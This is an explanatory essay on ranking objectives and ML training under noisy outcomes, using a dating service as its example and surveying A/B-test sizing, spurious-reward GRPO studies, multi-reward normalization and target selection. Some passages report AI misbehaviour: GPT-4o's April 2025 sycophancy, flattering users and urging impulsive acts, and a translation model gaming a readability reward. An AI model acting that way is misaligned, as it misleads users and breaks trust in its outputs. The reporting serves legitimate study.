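If half the people receive an action that changes the success rate by d, and the average success rate is p, the action explains a share R² = d² / (4p(1−p)) of the variation in outcomes. Even an R² of 0.03 can correspond to an action that raises the success rate from about 41% to 59%. An R² calculated from old records may not reflect the action's effect at all. If a service has always introduced people in the same way, its method explains none of the variation in past outcomes, but a different method could still make a large difference.

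None of this shows that a dating service can raise success by five points. But a service that can't tell who suits whom could still look for changes that help members in general, such as encouraging matched people to meet sooner.

### How much data it takes

A small effect on a noisy outcome takes many people to detect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the usual rule for comparing two groups of n people each. If σ² is the variance of the outcome, the standard error of the difference between the groups is σ√(2/n). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a test to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving d = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n and rounding up slightly gives n ≈ 16σ²/d². For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² = p(1−p), so

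n ≈ 16p(1−p)/d² per group

Here p can be the midpoint of the two rates. Suppose a service hopes to raise the share of people in a relationship after two years from 10% to 11%. To detect that rise, it needs 16 × 0.105 × 0.895 / 0.01², or about 15,000 people in each group, and two years. To detect a rise in replies from 30% to 33%, also a relative increase of 10%, it needs about 3,800 people in each group and a few days.

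Combining this rule with the formula for R² gives n ≈ 4/R². The action that raised success from 50% to 55% had an R² of 0.0025, so about 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect with a low R² takes more people, but a large service may well have enough.

The delay is probably the greater obstacle. In the two years one team waits for a single result about relationships, another could run a hundred week-long experiments on replies, each building on the last. This gives people a reason to choose replies as the target, but it does not make a system already training on relationships switch to replies.

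If a company ran the relationship test with only 3,800 people per group, it would have about a 30% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 11%. Many of the improvements it found would be false, especially if most new ideas don't work. Kohavi and colleagues cite success rates of about 10% for experiments at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. At that rate, by their formula, about 43% of the apparent improvements from tests this small would be false, compared with 22% for tests of the recommended size.

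### What fills the gap when data are too few

If the data can't settle which action is best, something else has to. One influence is regularization, which means penalizing a model for moving far from some default. For a prediction model, the default is often the overall average. For a policy, it is often the policy that training started from, π₀. With a common form of this penalty, the best policy is

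π(a|X) ∝ π₀(a|X) exp(r̂(X,a)/β)

where r̂ is the estimated reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the data show no difference between the actions, r̂ is the same for all of them and the policy stays at π₀. Suppose a company takes a ranking system that it built to maximize likes and retrains it with a strong penalty on a few hundred couples. The new system will still mostly maximize likes. Someone who saw only the finished system might conclude that it had drifted towards engagement, when in fact it had started there and barely moved.

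The way a system collects data can also favour some actions over others. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a simple method called ε-greedy, which usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. After a run of bad luck with the second lever, the method rarely tries it again, so it collects little data to correct its low estimate. After a run of good luck, it keeps pulling the lever, and the new data soon correct the high estimate. As the rate of random choices falls slowly towards zero, the probability that the method picks the safe lever approaches 1, even though both levers have the same average reward.

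This bias is an exception to the rule that noise doesn't redirect learning, and for a while it can favour a safe action over a risky one that is better on average. It could affect a service that rewards its system for the length of a relationship. If the reward were only whether a couple lasts two years, the bias wouldn't favour one of two equally good actions, because actions with the same success rate are equally noisy. Haupt and Narayanan also show that the bias can be removed in their setting by either giving more weight to results from actions the method was unlikely to choose or adding a bonus to the estimates for actions it has rarely tried.

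Luck matters most when a company compares many options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 100 equal options, the highest estimate is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value.

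Suppose a service tests 100 matching policies on 1,000 members each, and the true success rate is 10% for all of them. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the best policy will appear to succeed about 12.4% of the time. The company will adopt it, expect a large improvement and get none. But the policy won by luck, which is unrelated to its effect on engagement, so it is no more likely than the other 99 to raise replies in future.

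Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what past experience suggests. If earlier tests show that the true success rates of policies usually have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the company should believe only about 22% of the apparent gain, which lowers an estimate of 12.4% to about 10.5%. Retesting the winning policy on new members would also remove the bias.

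### Training on coin tosses

The most extreme test of learning from noise is to make the reward completely random. In one version of their experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve maths problems and used a coin toss to decide the reward for each answer. They trained the models with GRPO, which generates several answers to each problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

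The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on a test of 500 maths problems after training with rewards assigned by coin toss. Training with rewards for correct answers improved it by 29.1 points. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, but training with them strengthened the model's existing habit of writing computer code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were more often right than the others. After training, more than 90% did. The same random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

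Researchers disagree about why this happened. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of each word or word fragment. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. They argue that this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When they turned clipping off, the model no longer improved consistently, and whether it got better or worse in a given run was down to chance.

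Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing training methods. If rewards are random, the true policy gradient is zero, since no policy is better than any other. Two methods that follow this gradient closely left the model's performance flat, as theory predicts. GRPO and a related method, PPO, changed performance considerably, with GRPO raising it in one run and lowering it in another. The researchers also tried GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and it tended to favour whichever option was more likely at the start.

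Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their experiments it affected at most 0.2% of updates to individual words or fragments, and performance often improved when they turned it off. They suggest instead that random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that can be rewarded by chance. A weaker model trained on harder problems improved little and seemed to change at random. But Shao and colleagues had already noted a problem with explaining the gains this way. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are right too.

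Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each test problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 55% of the time, so it had probably seen the test before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains but random rewards did not. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers, including Shao and colleagues', had understated how well their models performed before training. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected format. In the 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains without genuine improvements in capability.

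Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) still found gains in some runs when they used newly generated problems. They trained two versions of the same OLMo model, saved at different stages of its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained more on average, so something about the starting model must matter besides the quality of the answers.

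Chance also had a large effect. In one set of 16 runs, the later version improved from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The best run alone would therefore give a badly inflated estimate of the usual effect of random rewards.

These explanations differ in how much they blame the training method, the starting model or the test. None of them involves the model replacing the intended goal with a more predictable one. The closest effect is that imperfect methods can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If a dating service started from a system trained on likes, such training could make the system optimize for likes even more strongly.

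### Training on real forecasts

Real outcomes are noisy too, but unlike coin tosses they contain some information. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read each question with news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability p. Its penalty was the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected penalty is

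E[(p − y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The best forecast is therefore the event's true probability, even though the model is trained only on whether the event happened. This is a case of the earlier result about squared error in which the conditional mean is a probability.

In tests on 1,265 later questions, training lowered the models' average Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199 (always saying 50% scores 0.25). Adding 100,000 automatically generated training questions and combining seven forecasts for each test question lowered it to 0.190. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Some of the improvement could have come from giving fewer unusable answers, which counted as 0.25. The betting market was still considerably more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151.

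The training method also made a large difference. Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, 1.0 scores better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, 0.9 scores better by 0.19. The 0.9 forecast is better on average because 1.0 loses much more when it's wrong than it gains when it's right. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size, so the model is rewarded more for 1.0, which scores better nine times out of ten.

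When Turtel and colleagues removed that step, only 8% of forecasts were so extreme. But the model sometimes switched languages mid-answer or wrote gibberish, so they had to add penalties for that. Both problems came from details of the training method, and researchers could find and reduce them while still training on the real outcome.

Forecasting systems can also learn from delayed outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day and stores the model's reasoning and forecasts. Once a question's answer is known, the system matches it to the stored forecast, calculates the reward and updates the model. The models' forecasts improved over time. A dating service could store its decisions the same way and update its policy as couples reach their second anniversary, although it would learn from each decision two years late.

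## What happens when a predictable signal is added to the objective

Noise in the outcome does not make a system that learns only from lasting relationships switch to replies, but few services rank by one outcome alone. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarize a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. They report that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, such as the chance of a click or a like, and that the full version often has hundreds more terms. In such a sum, a prediction can affect the ranking far more or far less than its weight suggests.

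### How much each part counts

Suppose a dating service scores each candidate for a member by

Score = a × Ĝ + b × L̂

where Ĝ is predicted engagement, L̂ is predicted relationship success, and a and b are the weights. Only differences between candidates affect their order. The influence of each part is therefore its weight times the standard deviation of its predictions across the member's candidates. A prediction that is the same for every candidate has no influence, however large its weight.

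If both outcomes are scaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of each outcome's best prediction equals its R². Suppose R² is 0.30 for engagement and 0.03 for success, the two predictions are uncorrelated, and both weights are 1. The variance of the score is then 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33, and engagement accounts for 0.30/0.33, or 91%, of it. To give both predictions equal influence, the service would have to weight success √(0.30/0.03), or about 3.2, times as heavily as engagement.

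If the predictions follow a bell curve, half the time they disagree about which of two random candidates is better. In those cases, the equally weighted score ranks the candidate with the higher predicted engagement first about 80% of the time.

These R² values have to measure how well differences among one member's candidates are predicted, because predicting how choosy the member is doesn't affect the ranking. The 0.30 is only an illustration. The 0.03 is close to what one platform at the workshop reported for a much easier task, predicting how users would answer survey questions about individual posts. Its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers, which is an R² of about 0.04.

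The imbalance grows if the service adds raw probabilities, because a rare yes-or-no outcome also has a small variance. If 30% of introductions lead to a reply and 10% to a relationship, the variances of the predictions are 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063 and 0.03 × 0.09 = 0.0027. Engagement then accounts for 96% of the score's variance.

Statisticians know the same problem from league tables. In *Ratings and rankings* (2011), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the overall score. The dean could divide each measure by its standard deviation, but correlations would still matter. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each of them explains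 66% of the variance in the new score, while publications explain 23%. (These figures overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

Something similar could happen in dating. Suppose a service standardizes three engagement predictions like those Meta lists for Facebook Dating, adds a standardized prediction of relationship success, and weights all four equally. If the engagement predictions correlate at 0.7 with one another and not at all with the success prediction, the success prediction accounts for 12% of the score's variance, instead of the 25% it would account for if all four were uncorrelated.

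### Is the lopsided score a mistake?

It depends on what the weights mean. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which gives the amount of one quantity that makes up for losing a unit of the other. If the service's owners really think that one standard deviation of engagement is worth as much as one of success, the lopsided ranking is the best one available. Let G and L be the actual outcomes. The expected value of showing a candidate with record X is

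E[aG + bL | X] = a E[G|X] + b E[L|X]

This is the score itself if the predictions are accurate averages. The table shows the average gain from picking the top-scoring of 100 candidates instead of a random one, in standard deviations of each outcome.

| Weights (engagement, success) | Gain in engagement | Gain in success | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 1, 1 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 1.44 |
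| 1, 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Equal weights give the largest sum. Success has little influence because the service can't raise it much by choosing among these candidates. Even ranking by predicted success alone gains only 0.43 standard deviations.

The ranking is wrong if the service included engagement only as a means to relationships. If members care only about success, the last row is best, and equal weights achieve less than a third of the possible gain. A good model of success already uses replies as evidence, so adding them to the objective again treats a reply as valuable in itself.

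Adding predicted replies to the objective does more harm if the candidates who attract replies tend to make worse partners. If the correlation between the two predictions is below about −0.32, the top candidates under equal weights have worse prospects than a random candidate. We don't know whether this happens in dating. On content platforms, many of the workshop's participants had found negative correlations between engagement and measures of quality.

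Another mistake is to read the weights as shares of influence. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common procedure in which experts divide 100 tokens among the parts of an index by importance. A product team that splits its tokens 50–50 between replies and relationships probably doesn't expect their influence to split 91–9. Dividing each prediction by its standard deviation would give the two equal influence, but the value of a unit of success relative to a unit of engagement would then depend on how good the models are. If the R² for success fell from 0.03 to 0.003, a unit of success would count as much as 10 units of engagement instead of 3.2, although nobody's values had changed.

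The score can also go wrong when the service has too little data to detect harm. Suppose a certain style of profile raises engagement by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers success by 0.4. If the score weights both equally, these profiles should rank slightly below average. The service has thousands of records of replies to them but has followed only 20 couples, so its estimate of the effect on success has a standard error of about 0.22. If such effects usually have a standard deviation of 0.1, a Bayesian model keeps only a sixth of the observed difference. On average it will estimate the harm at 0.07, so the service will promote these profiles.

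This caution is reasonable if profiles that attract replies are no more likely than others to harm relationships, because the errors then roughly cancel over many kinds of profile. But if those profiles are more likely to harm relationships, nearly all the errors favour engagement. A better model would start from the average success of profiles with similar engagement, not of all profiles.

Harm can also take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

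### The cost of a larger weight

If success has too little influence, we can raise its weight, but this also multiplies any error in the predictions. So far, we have assumed that L̂ is the best possible prediction, but a model that learns from a few thousand couples will add estimation error. Suppose this error has a variance of 0.03, the same as the real signal. It then makes up 8% of the score's variance when the weights are equal, and a third when success has a weight of 3.2.

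In the example with 100 candidates, raising the weight from 1 to 3.2 now increases the gain in success from 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations, while the gain in engagement falls from 1.25 to 0.79. The change may still be worthwhile for a service whose main goal is relationships, but it sacrifices more engagement and adds less success than it would with perfect estimates. If L̂ contained no information, a larger weight would only make the ranking more random.

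Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out how a platform should take noise into account. In their model, a user sees two items, one more valuable than the other, and the platform ranks them by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. Each behaviour has a "value-faithfulness", which is how much more likely the user is to do it with the valuable item. Its prediction also contains random error from limited training data. If these errors are independent, the weights most likely to put the valuable item first are

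weight on a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

One of their simulations has clicks with a faithfulness of 1 and an error variance of 0.1, and recommendations with a faithfulness of 3 and an error variance of 2. The formula gives clicks a weight of 10 and recommendations a weight of 1.5, although a recommendation reveals more about what the user values. With these weights, the valuable item comes first 99.6% of the time. If the platform ignored noise and gave clicks a weight of 1 and recommendations a weight of 3, the figure would be 95%, lower than the 99% from using clicks alone.

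A legitimate reason to put a large weight on a predictable signal is that the signal may be the clearest available evidence of what people value. The formula gives no weight to a behaviour that is easy to predict but unrelated to value.

Milli and colleagues also let the items' producers game the ranking, for example with misleading headlines. This does not change the best weights for the user. Gaming is equally hard for both producers, so they put in the same effort and their efforts cancel out. The producers are better off when the platform gives more weight to behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because they waste less effort. On a dating app, the producers are other members, who may spend hours on photographs and opening lines just to keep up. The result for users depends on gaming being equally hard for everyone, and would presumably fail if some members were much better at it.

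The formula was tested on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, using six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger). Each month's data determined the weights for ranking the next month's popular links. Facebook had given every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The formula's weights produced more user value than either Facebook's weights or weights based on faithfulness alone, and the top links contained less misinformation and came from better sources.

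The improvement in user value is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had no direct measure of value. They assumed that a "love" reaction indicated value and scored the other reactions by their correlation with "love". The experiment supports accounting for noise, but it can't show that the ranking gave people what they would want on reflection. The results on misinformation and source quality are more persuasive because they come from separate measures.

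Platforms struggle to estimate good weights even when their only goal is to keep users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testing many combinations requires large, long experiments, while estimates from ordinary usage data are biased by hidden differences between users.

### Several rewards in language-model training

Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to give answers that are, say, both correct and short. With GRPO, the method from the coin-toss experiments, they usually add up the rewards for each answer before comparing answers:

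Advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. This is the same influence calculation as for the dating score. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

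Researchers trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more between answers than the accuracy reward did. A Llama model trained with GRPO improved from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on accuracy. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model used to judge overall quality rated the trained model's answers above the original model's only 36% of the time.

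To correct this, Ichihara and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation before adding them. With this change, both scores rose slightly and the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes the same pattern in speech generation, where the reward with the larger spread improved faster until the developers normalized the rewards.

Normalization doesn't solve the problem of an unpredictable outcome, however. Suppose a dating service trained its model on actual replies and relationships, each scaled to a variance of 1. Most of the variation in relationships would be noise, and only 3% would depend on the candidate, compared with 30% for replies. The noise would average out over many cases, and replies would account for 91% of the remaining variation, the same share as in the ranking score.

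A reward with little variance can also slow training when it is the only reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings so that developers can use the predictions as a reward. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a language model is likely to write, training is slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Their lower bound on training time scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so a reward with a thousandth of the variance has a bound ten times as long. A less accurate reward with more variance can therefore produce a better model in a limited training run.

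### Easy rewards come first

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested separate normalization on harder tasks. They gave models one reward for solving a maths problem and another for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The length reward is easier to earn, because a model can shorten almost any answer but needs new skill to solve more problems. Their method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, then rescales the sum across the whole batch of questions. It mostly beat GRPO, but with both methods a small model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, and its accuracy dropped at first.

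Reducing the weight on length had surprisingly little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a larger model, the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better, and the model's accuracy on AIME rose above its starting level.

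| Larger model on AIME | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, rewarding any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, rewarding only correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

A dating service could reward replies only when a relationship follows, but it would have to wait years to find out which replies to reward.

Normalizing each reward separately helps an easy reward keep some of its influence after a model has mastered it, even though little variation is left. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers are short enough and one is too long. The length reward has a standard deviation of only 0.24, and dividing by it gives the long answer a penalty of 3.9. If half the answers are correct, a correct answer gains only 1 for correctness, so the long answer's total is strongly negative even if it is correct.

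Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce this effect by multiplying each normalized reward by the share of its range that the model has yet to earn. In the example, the penalty shrinks to 0.24 and the gain for being correct to 0.5, so the correct long answer scores higher. Their method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths tests, though these came from single training runs. They note that the unearned part of a reward may be unattainable. This would be a serious problem with relationships. Success rates might stay low whatever the service did, and the method would then keep giving a large weight to a mostly noisy reward.

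Other results cast doubt on GDPO itself. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same two kinds of reward. With GDPO, almost all the model's answers met the length limit, but its average accuracy on five maths tests fell from 33% before training to 15%. Adding the raw rewards together raised accuracy to 46%, and their method raised it to 47%. That method multiplies each normalized reward by its standard deviation, which undoes the separate normalization. Within a group of answers, the rewards therefore have the same relative influence as in the plain sum, and only the size of the update differs.

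Liu and colleagues started from models already trained to reason or follow instructions, while Jiang and colleagues' maths experiments used models without that training, which may explain some of the disagreement. On tests of software tool use, Jiang and colleagues also found GDPO slightly more accurate than adding the raw rewards. No normalization rule has proved best in every setting, so developers can't infer a reward's influence from its weight without checking its effect in training.

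### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an added signal going wrong comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models with many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

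The company said that such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the influence calculation. If developers add a second, uncorrelated reward with the same spread and don't change the weight of the first, the first reward's share of the variance still falls from 100% to 50%.

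OpenAI did not publish the weight or spread of each signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Its account suggests that the added signal contributed, but it doesn't show how much of the change the signal caused or that the ratings gained influence because they were easier to predict. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said only that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

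OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the company judged such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up could do well on these measures by being agreeable. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

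By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, improve its user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user trials looked good.

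## How people come to choose predictable targets

People at OpenAI put the thumbs-up signal in the company's objective. A team can replace a target that is hard to predict, whereas a training algorithm has to use the one it is given. If a dating service's model predicts lasting relationships poorly, its developers can train another model to predict replies and keep whichever scores better.

A team that works like this is itself an optimizer. It picks a target, trains a model, sees a weak score and tries a different target. After enough rounds it will have selected for targets that are easy to predict, even if nobody intended this. The results about noisy rewards don't apply here, because they all assume a fixed target.

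### Swapping a target that scores badly

Teams rarely publish the targets they abandon, so much of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight from education and seven from healthcare, about how they chose what their models should predict. Many wanted to predict something that no dataset records directly, such as a patient's need for care or a student's work ethic. They judged a possible target by its validity (whether it captured what they cared about), and also by how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work at another school or hospital.

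One researcher who wanted to predict the complications of diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome, but found it "quite hard to predict". The researcher switched to a measure of kidney function, which was more closely related to the biomarkers in the data. But the inputs overlapped with the definition of this outcome, so a good score might have meant very little. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about it in clinical use. A dating service could also get a misleadingly good score by predicting next week's app use from this week's.

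Another interviewee went ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUROC of 0.7 (AUROC is another name for the AUC described earlier). Several others also had firm cut-offs for accuracy, but their standards for validity were what Guerdan and colleagues call "elastic". They would tolerate an imperfect target if the stakes seemed low or if a change to the user interface could make up for it. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to be strict about accuracy because it is a single number, whereas judging validity requires weighing several kinds of evidence.

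An AUROC cut-off of 0.7 would rule out most outcomes that are as hard to predict as a lasting relationship. If half of all cases are positive and the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of about 0.12. An R² of 0.03 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.60, which is about what Shang and colleagues' models scored on speed dates. The cut-off may be sensible for a model that doctors will use to make decisions about individual patients, but it is a bad way to choose an objective, because an action with an R² of 0.0025 can still raise everyone's chance of success by five percentage points. A team that applied it would give up on improving relationships without finding out whether it could.

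The interviews also include cases in which people put the intended use ahead of a good score. One team built a tool to mark essays on a six-point scale, and found that the version that did best on the standard accuracy measure almost never gave a six. Students were submitting 30 or more attempts to get a perfect score, so the team adopted a different measure that left some chance of getting one. On another project, a data scientist had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests well, but then realised that doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everybody. The team could find no way round this, so the data scientist dropped the project.

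People also settled on worse targets for reasons other than predictability. One interviewee combined several measures of students' engagement with their lessons into one estimate. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the estimate when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data".

The fifteen participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their past projects, so their accounts can show that target switching happens but not how common it is.

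### When the records are missing

A team can also change its target before it knows how predictable anything is. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months that one of the two researchers spent working as a data scientist at a large American company while studying how its teams worked. The paper describes a project at a subsidiary it calls CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

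After some debate, the business team agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could lend to. The natural target was therefore each dealer's lending decisions, but few dealers shared them with CarCorp. The company did have approximate credit scores for about 100,000 people, a tenth of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of getting a loan, so the team set out to predict whose score was above 500.

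| What the team wanted to know | What it used instead |
|---|---|
| Is this a good lead? | Can a dealer lend to this person? |
| Can a dealer lend to this person? | Did a dealer approve the loan? |
| Did a dealer approve the loan? | Is the credit score above 500? |

Each replacement looks reasonable compared with the one before it, but the differences accumulate. If each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and is related to earlier measures only through that one, then after three replacements the correlation with the original measure is only 0.8³, or about 0.51. A team that compares each new target only with the previous one could move far from its goal through small changes. Passi and Barocas noticed a related change in how people talked. When a business analyst explained why the project had failed, he described the difficulty of separating people with slightly different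 credit scores, rather than of defining a good lead.

CarCorp's data scientists gave up on predicting dealers' decisions because they lacked the records, not because a model had performed badly. The new target was no easier to predict. Many people's scores were recorded only as between 476 and 525, a range that spanned the threshold, and the best models did little better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help, and the team decided against buying more detailed data without knowing whether it would help. Two months later, the company halted the project. The team never found a predictable target, so poor model performance can end a project as well as redirect it.

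### Choosing among 55 targets

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that tested the loop. The 48 participants were students in scientific and technical fields who had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to real problems. Each participant imagined being a data scientist at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, they chose a target for a model that would identify students with mental health problems so that the university could offer them therapy. In the other, the model would identify students whose academic performance had dropped so that the university could offer them tutoring.

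For each task, participants built a target from ten yes-or-no survey answers. They could use one answer alone or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The answers for mental health ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent handwashing. Whenever a participant tried a target, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity (also called recall), the share of the target group that the model identified.

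There were four versions of the software, and each participant used a different one for each task, so 24 people used each version.

| Version | Recommendations | Scores shown for a chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Performance |
| Performance First | All targets, ranked by model performance | Performance |
| Relevance First | All targets, ranked by relevance to the goal | Performance and relevance |
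| Pareto Front | Targets that no other target beat on both counts, listed first | Performance and relevance |

With the baseline version, participants on average began with relevant targets and moved gradually towards less relevant ones that a model could predict better. With Performance First, they began among the predictable targets and stayed there, although they looked at more relevant ones over time. With Relevance First, they also moved towards higher sensitivity but gave up less relevance. Those who used Pareto Front explored a narrower range and looked at 8.5 different targets on average, compared with 14.8 for the baseline.

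The final choices followed the same pattern. People who used the baseline version chose targets that were 1.16 standard deviations less relevant than the Pareto Front group's, and the models for those targets scored 0.84 standard deviations higher on sensitivity. The Performance First group's choices were about 1.3 standard deviations less relevant than those of either group that saw relevance scores.

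Participants seem not to have noticed. Whichever version they used, they rated their final target as moderately relevant on average and were about equally satisfied with it. They also said they had given similar importance to relevance and performance. Guo and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Participants could watch the sensitivity figure rise, but they had to judge relevance for themselves unless the software scored that too.

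The relevance scores came from a language model that measured how similar a target's description was to the goal's. The scores agreed with students' judgments about as well as the students agreed with each other. However, the groups who saw the scores may have chosen higher-scoring targets partly because they were following the scores. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with relevance scores based on the participants' own comparisons of targets. The groups came out in the same order, but the gap between the baseline and Pareto Front groups shrank to 0.75 standard deviations and was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066). The evidence that a ranking by performance leads people towards less relevant targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that people choose such targets on their own.

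Guo and colleagues also built the conflict between relevance and performance into the task. For mental health, they selected answers for which the conflict already existed. For academic performance, they relabeled the same data so that the most relevant description went with the least predictable answer. The experiment shows how people respond to such a conflict, but not how often it arises in real projects. The task had no right answer, since the instructions told participants to consider both relevance and sensitivity, so some of the shift in their choices may have been a reasonable compromise.

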